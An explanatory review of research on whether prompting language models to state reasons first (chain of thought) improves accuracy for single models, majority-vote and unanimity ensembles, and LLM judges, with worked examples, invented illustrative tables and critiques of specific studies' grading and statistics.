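# Does stating reasons make language models more accurate, alone and when several must agree?

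## What does it mean to require a model's reasons, and how is the effect measured?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People get answers from it by giving it a question to continue from, and many also instruct it to write out its reasons before it answers. The reasons a model writes in support of its answer are its *rationale*, or stated reasons. People ask for a rationale because they hope it will improve the answer and they want something a person can check. Some systems also put the same question to several models and act only when enough of them agree.

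Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A model was asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When prompted for the answer alone, the model replied 27. This kind of reply is a *direct answer*. When the prompt led it to write its working first, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9. This working is a *chain of thought*, a step-by-step rationale that comes before the final answer.

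If three models are given the apples question, two might answer 9 and the third 27. The group's answer could then be 9, by majority vote, or the group could give no answer because the models disagree. The models could also read one another's working and try again. The rationale serves a different purpose in each case, so an experiment that measures the effect of reasons on one model doesn't establish their effect on the group.

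### How written reasons can change an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It runs all the text so far through a fixed stack of processing layers to get a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again on the longer text. Everything the model has already written is therefore part of the input for the next token.

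In the apples problem, a model that must answer at once has to do both the subtraction and the addition before it produces its first token. If it can write "23 - 20 = 3" first, only 3 + 6 remains. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that in one run through the layers, information can pass through only as many steps as there are layers. A longer question adds parallel computation but no more sequential steps. Writing a token and feeding it back in adds another run, so a chain of a thousand tokens gives the model a thousand runs in sequence. This matters most when each step needs the result of the one before. One of the paper's test tasks is to multiply a long list of elements in order, and a chain that records the running product after each element reduces the task to a series of single multiplications.

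This mechanism doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the model's mistakes also become input. A model that writes "23 - 20 = 13" will probably go on to answer 19.

The order of the two parts matters for the same reason. In a *rationale-first* reply, the reasons come before the answer and can influence it. In an *answer-first* reply, the explanation comes after the answer and cannot affect it unless the model revises. The instruction to explain is still in the prompt, though, and that alone might shift the answer a little. Answer-first prompts are useful as a control because they require the same kind of explanation but prevent it from influencing the answer.

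*Faithfulness* is how far a stated rationale reflects what actually produced the answer. A rationale can change the answer without being faithful, so accuracy and faithfulness need separate tests. Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as "an interpretable window" into a model's behaviour that suggests how the model might have reached its answer, but they added that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question. The argument from depth does not establish faithfulness because, as He and colleagues point out, it holds whether or not the chain is faithful, or even readable by a person.

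### Where the practice comes from

Before 2022, researchers had taught models to write intermediate steps by training them on large collections of written solutions. To steer a model without training, they usually put a few solved examples in the prompt, each a question followed by its answer. Wei and colleagues added the intermediate steps to each example, a method they named chain-of-thought prompting, and the models imitated the pattern on new questions. For most of their arithmetic tests, they used the same eight examples, which they wrote by hand. Later work found that an instruction such as "think step by step" could elicit the steps without any examples.

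Many current models also reason without being instructed to. A *reasoning model* has been trained to produce a long chain of thought before it replies, often out of the user's sight. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Thinking*, lists this behaviour as on by default in the company's recent models, and developers cannot switch it off in several of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Users see at most a summary of the chain. OpenAI likewise withholds the text of its models' reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets the amount of reasoning to "none". According to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, the Gemini models also reason by default.

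Reasoning models complicate the idea of a direct answer. In 2022, an experimenter who asked for only the answer could see whether the model wrote anything before it. A reasoning model may generate thousands of hidden tokens before a one-word reply. Some developers let users turn off hidden reasoning, but *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models often then keep reasoning in the visible reply.

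### Three ways to combine answers

The simplest way to get several answers is to ask one model several times. A model that always takes the most probable next token gives much the same reply each time, but if a program instead draws each token at random according to its probability, the replies differ. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this kind of sampling in a method called *self-consistency*. For each question in their main experiments, they drew 40 chains of thought, set the reasoning aside, and took the most common final answer. They thought that sound lines of reasoning, even when they differ, would tend to reach the same answer more often than faulty ones. They called the method a "self-ensemble" because it uses a single model, whereas an ensemble usually combines separately trained models.

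If a model misreads a question in the same way every time, 40 samples will repeat the mistake. The second method therefore uses different models. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve each problem once, without seeing the others' work, and then compared their final answers. The gain from such a panel depends on *error correlation*, the degree to which the models tend to be wrong on the same questions, and is small when that correlation is high.

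In both of these methods, a rationale may change what each model or sample answers before the vote, but no other voter reads it. In *deliberation*, the models read each other's answers or reasons and may revise their own. *L-MAD* (2026), on debate among models over legal questions, similarly distinguishes voting, which keeps the lines of reasoning independent until the last step, from consensus, which requires the models to negotiate until they converge. Reading another model's rationale can lead a model to a wrong answer as well as a right one. In the apples case, the model that said 27 might correct its error, or it might persuade the other two to abandon 9.

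### Majority, unanimity and the questions left unanswered

A *majority vote* takes the answer that most of the models or samples give independently. A *unanimity rule* accepts an answer only when every model gives it, and otherwise abstains or passes the case on, for example to a human reviewer. In *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs* (2025), three models each chose an answer and wrote a justification for it. The paper sorts the outcomes into full agreement, partial agreement (two against one) and no agreement. The two rules differ only in cases of partial agreement, where a majority vote accepts the answer that two models gave and a unanimity rule accepts none.

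Thresholds between the two are possible, and they are also used in deliberation to set when a discussion ends. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares discussions that end at more than 50% agreement, more than 66%, and full agreement. Unanimity after a discussion is a different kind of evidence from unanimity among models that answered independently, since some models may merely have adopted the others' answer.

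A group that may abstain needs two numbers to describe it. Take N questions, and say the group reaches the required agreement on some of them, with C of its agreed answers right and E wrong. Then:

- *coverage*, the share of questions on which the group reaches the required agreement, is (C + E) / N;
- *agreed-answer accuracy*, the share of agreed answers that are right, is C / (C + E).

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same formula for coverage and pairs it with selective risk, the error rate E / (C + E), which equals one minus agreed-answer accuracy. Either number can mislead alone. A group that agreed on only one question in a hundred and got it right would have an agreed-answer accuracy of 100%. According to *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a more selective system can be wrong less often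 but answers fewer questions.

Requiring agreement raised the accuracy of Liu's four-model panel without improving the models themselves. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the panel's most common answer was right 95.6% of the time. When Liu accepted only unanimous answers, accuracy rose to 99.5% and coverage fell to 85%. Accepting answers that three of the four models shared gave 98.5% accuracy at 94% coverage. These percentages imply that the unanimity rule accepted about 425 answers, of which about two were wrong, and set aside about 75 problems. The most common answer was right on roughly 55 of those 75, so the rule's value depends on how the problems it sets aside are handled.

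### The experiment that would settle the question

For one model, the *rationale effect* is accuracy with a rationale minus accuracy without one, all else equal. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured it in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* by giving models the same questions under two prompts, one that encouraged step-by-step reasoning and one that told the model to answer immediately.

Keeping all else equal takes some care. Sprague and colleagues checked where the answer appeared in each reply to make sure that the direct prompts produced early answers. For each model and set of questions, they also adjusted the program that extracts the answer from the text, because a right answer that the program misses is counted as wrong. A chain of thought still uses far more computation than a direct answer, and they argue that a fair comparison would match the computation, for instance by letting the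 direct side combine answers from several prompts.

An experimenter needs four measurements to learn whether a group depends on reasons more than a single model does: the accuracy of the single model and of the group, each with and without reasons, on the same questions. The figures below are invented.

| Invented figures | Direct answer | Rationale first | Rationale effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model (average of the three) | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
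| Majority vote of the three models | 65% | 81% | +16 points |

The *interaction* is the rationale effect for the group minus the rationale effect for one model. In this made-up case it is 16 − 12 = +4 points, so removing the reasons lowers the vote's accuracy by 4 points more than it lowers a single model's. An interaction of zero would mean that both lose the same amount, and a negative one that the group loses less. Reading down the table gives the same +4, since voting adds 5 points to direct answers and 9 points to reasoned ones. A study that fills only one row or one column, however large the study is, cannot measure the interaction. For example, knowing that a vote of reasoning models beats one reasoning model by 9 points is not enough to work out what voting would have added without the reasons.

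The bottom row is harder to fill under a unanimity rule, because the group answers only the questions on which all its models agree. Suppose the same invented models, given 100 questions, agree on 50 when they answer directly and get 45 of those right. With rationales, they agree on 60 and get 54 right. Accuracy on agreed answers is 90% both times, so the rationale effect by that measure is zero, even though the group gives nine more right answers and one more wrong one with rationales. The 90% also can't be compared directly with the single model's 60% or 72%, because the single model answered every question. A fair account of a unanimity rule has to report coverage as well as accuracy, both with and without rationales.

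Any version of the experiment has two further difficulties. The first is that an interaction is a difference between two differences, so it includes the sampling error of all four cells. With 500 separate questions in each cell of the table above, the standard error of the interaction would be about 4 points, as large as the interaction itself. Using the same questions in every cell usually reduces the standard error, because a hard question tends to be hard in all of them. The second difficulty is that accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If the three models had scored 92% together without reasons, reasons could have added at most 8 points to the vote, and the interaction would have been negative regardless of what the rationales did.

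No known study measures all four cells for one system on one set of questions. The interaction therefore has to be estimated from studies that measure only some of the cells, often with different models and tasks.

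## Does stating reasons first make a single model more accurate on questions with a known answer?

Stating reasons first usually makes a single model more accurate when the answer takes several steps of calculation. On questions that mostly test knowledge or common sense, the average gain in older tests was close to zero, though some newer models gain more. On some tasks, stating reasons first lowers accuracy, and researchers disagree about why.

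### A sum worked both ways

Consider (17 × 6 − 24) ÷ 3 + 19. A model that writes a chain of thought can take it one operation at a time:

- 17 × 6 = 102
- 102 − 24 = 78
- 78 ÷ 3 = 26
- 26 + 19 = 45

As in the apples problem, each line needs only one operation, whereas a model answering directly has to compute the whole answer in a single run through its layers. If the problem had ten more operations, the chain would have ten more easy lines, but a model answering directly would still have only one run.

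*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares a model's written steps to the notebook a person uses for a sum too long to do in their head. The researchers gave ChatGPT models short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and told the models to reply as briefly as possible without explaining. Writing out steps had helped the models avoid the tempting answers, but they still solved most of the puzzles without doing so, so a direct answer is not necessarily a guess.

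Research on reasoning models supports the idea that the benefit comes from extra steps in sequence. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on what changes inside a model when developers train it to reason at length. It reports that the model's effective depth, roughly how many of its layers do useful work on each token, stays about the same. The improvement comes from the longer text the model can draw on.

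A long written chain of thought may still be more than the model needs. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each token, from a chain of thought into the direct prompt and noted which ones led to the right answer. They used these to build a direction for each question, then shifted the direct prompt's last hidden state in that direction once, before the model wrote anything. Over 25 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46% with direct answers, 69% with a chain of thought and 85% with the shift, which used a tenth of the chain's tokens. The corresponding averages for Qwen 2.5 7B were 52%, 77% and 86%.

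This method shows that these models could often have reached the right answer with far less text. It works only on questions with known answers, because sorting the states into good and bad requires the answer. It also doesn't refute the explanation from serial steps, since a state copied from the middle of a chain may contain results the chain has already worked out.

### Where the gains were in 2024

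The broadest measurement of the rationale effect comes from Sprague and colleagues. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 separate comparisons. The average gains differed sharply by type of task:

| Type of task | Average gain from a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Symbolic (e.g. sorting words, finding a shortest path) | 14.2 points |
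| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logic | 6.9 points |
| Everything else | 0.7 points |

They then ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models and saw the same pattern. The largest gains for a single model were 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 41.6 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. Models gained little or nothing on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. A typical commonsense question is where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer, a waterfall, takes little calculation.

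Models score higher with a chain of thought on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans dozens of school and professional subjects, but the gain seems to come mostly from calculation. Sprague and colleagues split the results by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Items with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. On the rest, direct answers were almost exactly as accurate. The equals sign is a crude marker of calculation, since a model may write an equation when the question doesn't call for one, but such a lopsided split is hard to explain otherwise.

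The number of steps a question takes doesn't by itself determine whether stating reasons first improves accuracy. Ten of the 14 models improved consistently on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions each depend on several unstated facts. But the models showed no overall gain on MuSiQue, which also requires them to chain facts together. Sprague and colleagues think the steps must involve enough to work out and keep track of for writing them down to help.

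They tested this idea by separating the plan from its execution. For GSM8K, the model first wrote a short Python program to solve the problem. It then either answered directly from the program, worked through it step by step, or passed it to a Python interpreter. Most of the gain over direct answers came from working through the program, and little came from having it. Running it in the interpreter was more accurate than either in most settings. In the sum above, the expression is the plan and the four lines carry it out. A calculator would carry it out more reliably, but there is no equivalent tool for the river question.

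An earlier and much smaller study found more benefit outside mathematics. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit et al., 2024) tested six models in early 2023 on 198 science, medical and commonsense questions, scoring agreement with the correct answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 rose from 0.71 with a plain question to 0.83 with the best of nine reasoning prompts, while Google's Flan-T5 fell from 0.49 to 0.44 with the same prompt. GPT-4's gain is probably somewhat inflated because the best prompt was picked after the fact. The two confidence intervals also overlap slightly.

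### What newer models gain

When developers let users switch off a model's hidden reasoning, researchers can test the same model with it (*thinking mode*) and without it (*non-thinking mode*). But a model in non-thinking mode may still reason in its visible reply, as *HyperThink* (2026) notes. When it does, the experiment compares a lot of reasoning with some reasoning rather than none, and probably understates the full effect.

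Some recent gains are large. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested models on long lists of records. When the task was to find the record at a given position, a Qwen model's accuracy rose from 13% in non-thinking mode to 98% in thinking mode, and a Gemma model's rose from 26% to 78%. When the task was to count the records in a category, Qwen rose from 32% to 96% and Gemma from 30% to 62%. Both tasks require a running tally, which a model can keep in its written steps. The two modes also had different instructions and output limits, so the written steps may not account for the whole gain.

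In *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026), the models answered questions about facts that changed as they read. Thinking helped both Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5. The biggest improvement, 15.4%, was on questions that link several facts from different places, while counting questions improved by 8.0%. The paper's explanation for the smaller gain is that counting requires the model to track only one thing. That explanation doesn't generalize well, since Qwen gained 64 points on counting in the other study. A chain of thought seems to help more with counting when the count is harder to keep without one.

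Large recent models can also gain from reasoning on tasks with no obvious arithmetic. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) had models sort astronomical alerts into five classes, with 1,500 items per run. Thinking mode raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model. A mid-sized Qwen3.5 model did about equally well with or without it, and the smallest did clearly worse with it. Model size may therefore matter as much as the type of question, although one specialised task can't establish that.

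On other tasks, the newer results are similar to the older ones. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) tested multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, and found that a chain of thought made little difference on perception tasks and sometimes hurt performance. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) asked models to predict how particular people had answered survey questions. Thinking mode changed accuracy by at most 2 points and made each prediction 3 to 21 times slower.

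*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling a model to think step by step still helps if the model already reasons in private. Eight models answered 198 PhD-level science questions, 25 times per prompt. Among the models without built-in reasoning, the instruction raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with a prompt that demanded only the answer. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. A reasoning model may still reason in private when told to answer directly, so its results mostly show the effect of adding the instruction, not the value of reasoning itself.

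### How a small average can hide many changed answers

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested MedGemma, Google's medical language model, on 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The 4-billion-parameter version answered each question twice, once with just a letter and once after an instruction to think step by step. Accuracy was 5.7 points lower with the chain of thought. Their question-by-question comparison shows how that came about:

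| | Right with a chain of thought | Wrong with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with a direct answer** | 1,511 | 750 |
| **Wrong with a direct answer** | 512 | 1,410 |

The chain turned 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right, a net loss of 238. That is about one question in 18, but the outcome changed on 1,262 questions, or 30% of them. If those changes had been split evenly between the two directions, the average effect would have been zero. Always choosing the better of the two replies would have got 2,773 questions right (66%), compared with 2,261 for direct answers alone.

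The study is weaker evidence that the reasoning itself lowered accuracy. The counts in the table give 54.1% accuracy for direct answers and 48.4% with a chain of thought, but the paper's headline figures are 47.6% and 41.9%. At least one set of numbers must be wrong, but the gap is 5.7 points in both, so the discrepancy doesn't change the comparison.

Grading is a more serious problem. The researchers limited each reply to 256 tokens, and their program took the first valid letter as the answer. A chain that opens with "A) Tuberculosis" and goes through the options in turn could therefore be counted as an A, whatever it concluded. One of the printed failures opens that way, runs out of tokens before reaching a conclusion, and is recorded as an A. In all three printed failures with lettered options, the chain starts by discussing option A and the recorded answer is A. Over the whole test, the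 program recorded A for 52% of the chains and 46% of the direct answers, although A was correct only 32% of the time.

Sadanandan and Behzadan answer the worry about grading by noting that only 2.1% of the chains had no readable letter. That figure doesn't count letters that the program misread, so some of the 750 spoiled answers may be grading errors. The result also depended on the prompt. With three solved examples in the prompt, the chain of thought *raised* accuracy, from 35.7% to 40.8%. A stripped-down version of the direct prompt scored 4.6 points below the standard one, a difference nearly as large as the supposed effect of reasoning.

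Large numbers of offsetting changes also occur where grading is less of a concern. Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions each model got right on all 25 attempts. On this measure, Gemini Pro 1.5 fell by 17.2% with step-by-step prompting, even though the prompting generally raised average accuracy in models of its type. Both can happen, for example, if a model gets an easy question right 25 times out of 25 with direct answers and 23 times with step-by-step prompting, while a hard question goes from 5 to 15. Average accuracy would rise from 60% to 76%, but the model would no longer get either question right every time. People who need the same right answer on every run may therefore be worse off with step-by-step prompting, even when it raises the average. Self-consistency, which takes the most common of many answers, would still get the easy question right.

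### Tasks on which thinking lowered accuracy

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models on six tasks that people do worse when they deliberate. A chain of thought significantly lowered the accuracy of leading models on three of them. These were implicit statistical learning (picking up a regularity from examples without being told the rule), visual recognition, and learning categories whose pattern has exceptions. Because the researchers chose the tasks to look for harm, the result can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. Human performance is a useful but unreliable guide to where a chain of thought harms models, since it correctly predicted harm on only three of the six tasks.

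The clearest case of thinking mode doing harm involves palindromes. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested models on small operations with letters, such as counting the characters in a word or deciding whether it reads the same backwards. Qwen3.6-27B answered 800 palindrome questions in each mode, with zero, one or four solved examples in the prompt:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Non-thinking | Thinking |
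|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Thinking improved accuracy when the model was given no examples. With one or four examples, it reduced accuracy, almost entirely because the model failed to recognise real palindromes. The statistics for four examples imply that thinking changed about 55 answers from right to wrong and about 2 from wrong to right. MedGemma's net loss of 5.7 points was similar to the 6.6-point loss on palindromes, but it came from changes in both directions. Unreadable replies can't explain the palindrome result, because there weren't any.

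Larni and colleagues found hardly any difference between thinking and non-thinking modes for Gemma4-31B on the four easiest tasks, where it had little room to improve. They also cite DeepSeek-R1-32B's strong scores in thinking mode as evidence that thinking can help. The comparison with its "non-thinking" mode is weak evidence, because that setting only changes how the researchers account for the model's reasoning and doesn't turn it off. More generally, they warn that changing modes can also change the prompt format and output length, so they treat the mode as a setting users can choose and not as a clean test of the chain of thought.

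Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, gives mixed results. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three sets of multiple-choice questions:

- On ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, the reasoning models did better in every pairing.
- On ToMATO, which uses conversations between characters, they did worse in every pairing.
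- On HiToM, which asks what one character thinks another believes, sometimes four levels deep, the results went both ways.

Some of these pairings compare different models, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, so training may account for part of the gap. The Qwen3 pairings are better controlled because each runs the same weights in two modes. On HiToM, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55.8% to 48.1% but raised Qwen3-32B's from 58.6% to 68.0%. The two modes also differed in which questions they solved. At HiToM's hardest level, Qwen3-32B solved 58 questions in both modes, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without.

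*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions meant to be trivial for people and confusing for models. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres away, and the model must say whether to walk or sail there. Thinking mode raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. It had much larger effects on some types of question, in both directions. GPT-5.4 gained 26.7 points on questions about social intent but lost 26.7 on questions about everyday physics, and Opus lost 20 points on questions that depend on what a phrase covers.

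Those large swings rest on very few replies, because each type has only five questions. The paper describes ten runs per question but also reports 300 responses per model, which works out to three runs per question, or 15 replies per type. A loss of 26.7 points would then be four replies out of 15. The small overall gain is more believable than the claim that thinking lowers accuracy on physics questions.

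### Why more reasoning might do harm

Researchers call it *overthinking* when a chain runs long without improving the answer, or makes it worse. According to Hu and colleagues, many studies find that accuracy rises with the length of the chain and then declines, and that wrong answers tend to come with longer chains than right ones. That pattern doesn't show that length causes mistakes, because hard questions produce both long chains and wrong answers. Three explanations propose how the chain itself could cause mistakes.

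**Errors that build up.** Later steps inherit earlier mistakes, so a longer chain has more chances to go wrong. If each step is right 98% of the time and the model never catches an error, a chain of four steps would succeed about 92% of the time and a chain of 50 steps about 36% of the time. Real chains can include corrections, so this calculation doesn't measure how often errors build up in practice.

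Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute MedGemma's losses to compounding errors because 90.7% of a sample of 200 spoiled answers came with more than 500 characters of reasoning. That would be evidence against long chains only if the chains that led to correct answers were shorter. Analysing four options will often take more than 500 characters whether or not the answer is correct, so the explanation remains a conjecture for this study.

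Even where it is well established that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, researchers disagree about the cause. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes earlier work that attributes the decline to errors at each step, at a rate that depends on the step's difficulty. The paper itself proposes that the cause is the limited capacity of attention, the part of the network that lets a model draw on earlier text. It also cites a finding that wrong responses used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. The researchers who reported this called the problem *underthinking*, because the models dropped lines of thought too early. A long chain of reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can therefore result from abandoning several ideas too early as well as from pursuing one for too long.

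Changing the length deliberately is a better test, and Gong and colleagues did this with two models. When they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3 from its lowest setting to its highest, its accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% to 69.3%. The same change made almost no difference on the easier ToMATO and ToMBench questions. Cutting off Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its HiToM accuracy to 70.6%, well above its score in either normal mode. A little reasoning also helped models that don't normally do much. Telling DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step raised its HiToM accuracy from 66.5% to 72.3%.

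A limit on output length may explain these measured effects of allowing more or less reasoning. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens for every model that let them set a limit. If hidden reasoning counted towards the cap, a model that reasoned for too long would have reached it before answering. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English. A forced stop at 1,500 tokens would then help only by ensuring that the model gave an answer. Repeating the experiment with a much higher cap would show whether long reasoning itself caused the errors.

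**Reasoning may lead a model to abandon a right first answer.** In one reply about acute gout, MedGemma wrote that colchicine is effective for flares and then discussed the drug's side effects, but its recorded answer was allopurinol, which doctors avoid during an attack. Tang suggests that something similar happened on the BrainBench questions where thinking hurt, and that deliberation led the model away from a correct first intuition. This too is a conjecture, because BrainBench compares only the final answers from two modes and doesn't establish that the thinking model ever had the right answer.

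To measure how often a model abandons a right answer, a researcher would have to interrupt its reasoning at several points, make it answer each time, and count the changes from right to wrong. Hu and colleagues describe work on reasoning models that comes close to this. When the models went back over their work, they mostly confirmed what they already had and rarely changed the final answer. So models probably don't abandon a right answer in most long chains of reasoning, though doing so could still explain many of the failures on a set of trick questions. Hu and colleagues also report evidence that overthinking often begins when a model's initial answer conflicts with its later reasoning, which is when the model would be most likely to change its answer.

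Stating reasons can also make a wrong first guess harder to correct. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) cites studies in which models explored few alternatives and their reasoning drifted towards biases they already had or the prompt had introduced.

**Reasoning back from the options.** A model that can see the possible answers may look for reasons to pick one instead of working out the answer. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the options from HiToM, where the answer always appears in the story. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 48.1% to 62.9% in thinking mode but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% in non-thinking mode. Thinking therefore lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 8 points when the options were visible and raised it by about 12 points when they were removed.

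This is the best-supported of the three explanations, because the researchers changed one thing and the effect of thinking reversed within a single model. They measured the harm from the options, but the claim that the models were matching options instead of deducing is an interpretation based on reading the chains. Long lists of options could also hurt accuracy by making the chains longer and more likely to hit the cap. One printed HiToM question offers 15 containers in which a pumpkin might be hidden, and checking each one against the story takes a lot of tokens.

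To try to fix this, Gong and colleagues hid the options while the model reasoned and showed them only when it had to choose. Accuracy improved on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where many questions have several reasonable answers. For example, when asked why one child smiles at another, a model that had not seen the options could settle on a sensible explanation that was not among them.

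## Do reasons help when the task is to label, compare or grade?

Asking for reasons has a small effect on these tasks, and the effect varies with the model and the set-up. In a 2026 test of 12 models, asking for reasons slightly raised average agreement with people when the models graded several qualities at once, and slightly lowered it when they graded one quality at a time. The weakest models gained most, partly because they gave more readable verdicts when they also had to give reasons.

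### How judging differs from calculating

Developers often use one language model, called a *judge*, to grade another's work. The judge usually reads a question with two answers and decides which is better, or that they tie. One question in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a test of such judges, asks for Chris Tucker's first film. Answer A gives *House Party 3*. Answer B gives *Friday*, then says that this was not the debut and gives *Panther*. To see that A is right, the judge only has to recall the actor's films, and writing two sentences about the answers won't supply that information if the judge lacks it. The usual explanation of why a chain of thought helps with arithmetic, that it keeps a running total, doesn't apply here. A rationale might still help by making the judge check both answers before deciding.

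The right answer is also less certain than in arithmetic, because researchers usually score a judge against a person's preference. In another pair from the same test, both answers list the selling points of an online survey tool. The human annotator preferred A because it was richer and more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred B, saying that A confused the general benefits of online software with what sets one survey tool apart. That counts as an error, although many readers would accept the reason.

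People often disagree about such pairs. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate students compare pairs of answers, with two students judging each pair. The two students disagreed on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. No judge can match both students when they disagree, so a low score doesn't always mean poor judgement.

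### Twelve judges, with and without rationales

Mikhailov and colleagues collected 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer or a tie on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 judged the same pairs, either on all five criteria in one request (a joint call) or on each criterion in its own request (a separate call). With either kind of call, the models gave only verdicts or first wrote one or two sentences of reasons per criterion.

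The main score is *macro-F1*. The F1 score for each label is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is how often the judge is right when it uses the label, and recall R is how many of the cases with that label it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for A, B and tie, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. This matters because ties dominate some criteria. In English, annotators called 96% of the safety comparisons ties. A judge that always answered "tie" would be 96% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be about 33%, the average of 98% for ties and zero for both A and B. A verdict that the scoring program cannot read counts as an error.

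| Average macro-F1 of the 12 judges | Verdicts only | Rationale first | Rationale effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint calls | 38.3 | 39.6 | +1.4 |
| Separate calls | 38.1 | 36.6 | −1.5 |

(The effects come from unrounded scores.)

The whole net gain in joint calls came from the three weakest judges, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini, which improved by 7.0 points on average. Six of the other nine judges got worse, and the published averages imply that the nine lost about half a point on average.

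Much of the weak judges' gain came from better formatting. The scoring program could read only about 70% of the verdicts they gave without rationales, and asking for rationales raised that share by 10.9 percentage points. If the newly readable verdicts were about as good as the rest, they would account for roughly half of the 7-point gain. But Llama 3.1 70B's share of readable verdicts fell from 97.9% to 83.5% when it was asked for rationales.

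Mikhailov and colleagues checked the role of format in two ways. Among the seven judges with at least 90% readable verdicts in all four conditions, rationales made no difference in joint calls (0.0 points) and lowered macro-F1 by 2.0 points in separate calls. In the other check, they kept all the judges but dropped any language in which a judge's verdicts were often unreadable, and the gain from rationales in joint calls rose to 2.4 points. Rationales therefore probably improved some judges' decisions as well as their formatting, but those seven judges didn't benefit.

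The loss in separate calls was more consistent than the gain in joint calls. In separate calls, average macro-F1 fell in all seven languages, though the fall in Hindi was negligible and the Spanish and Yoruba results were also compatible with no change. In joint calls, the effect ranged from a gain of 4.8 points in Spanish to a loss of 1.7 in French.

Both average effects are small compared with the effect of rewording the prompt. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three wordings of the joint prompt without rationales. For a given judge and language, the best and worst wordings differed by an average of 5.5 to 9.6 points, depending on the criterion. They tested rationales with only one wording per language, chosen for its results in joint calls without rationales, which may have given the verdict-only condition a slight advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 also reason privately by default, even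 when asked only for verdicts.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Mikhailov and colleagues also took majority votes, but only of verdicts from joint calls without rationales. The vote of the five best judges scored 48.9, just below the 49.4 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored alone. Larger groups did worse, with 46.5 for nine judges and 45.7 for all twelve. The top five averaged 46.4 individually, 2.5 points below their vote, so voting would have helped someone who didn't know in advance which judge was best.

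The vote gained so little because the judges were often wrong on the same comparisons. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The top five judges averaged 0.46 with one another and 0.28 with the human annotators. When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%.

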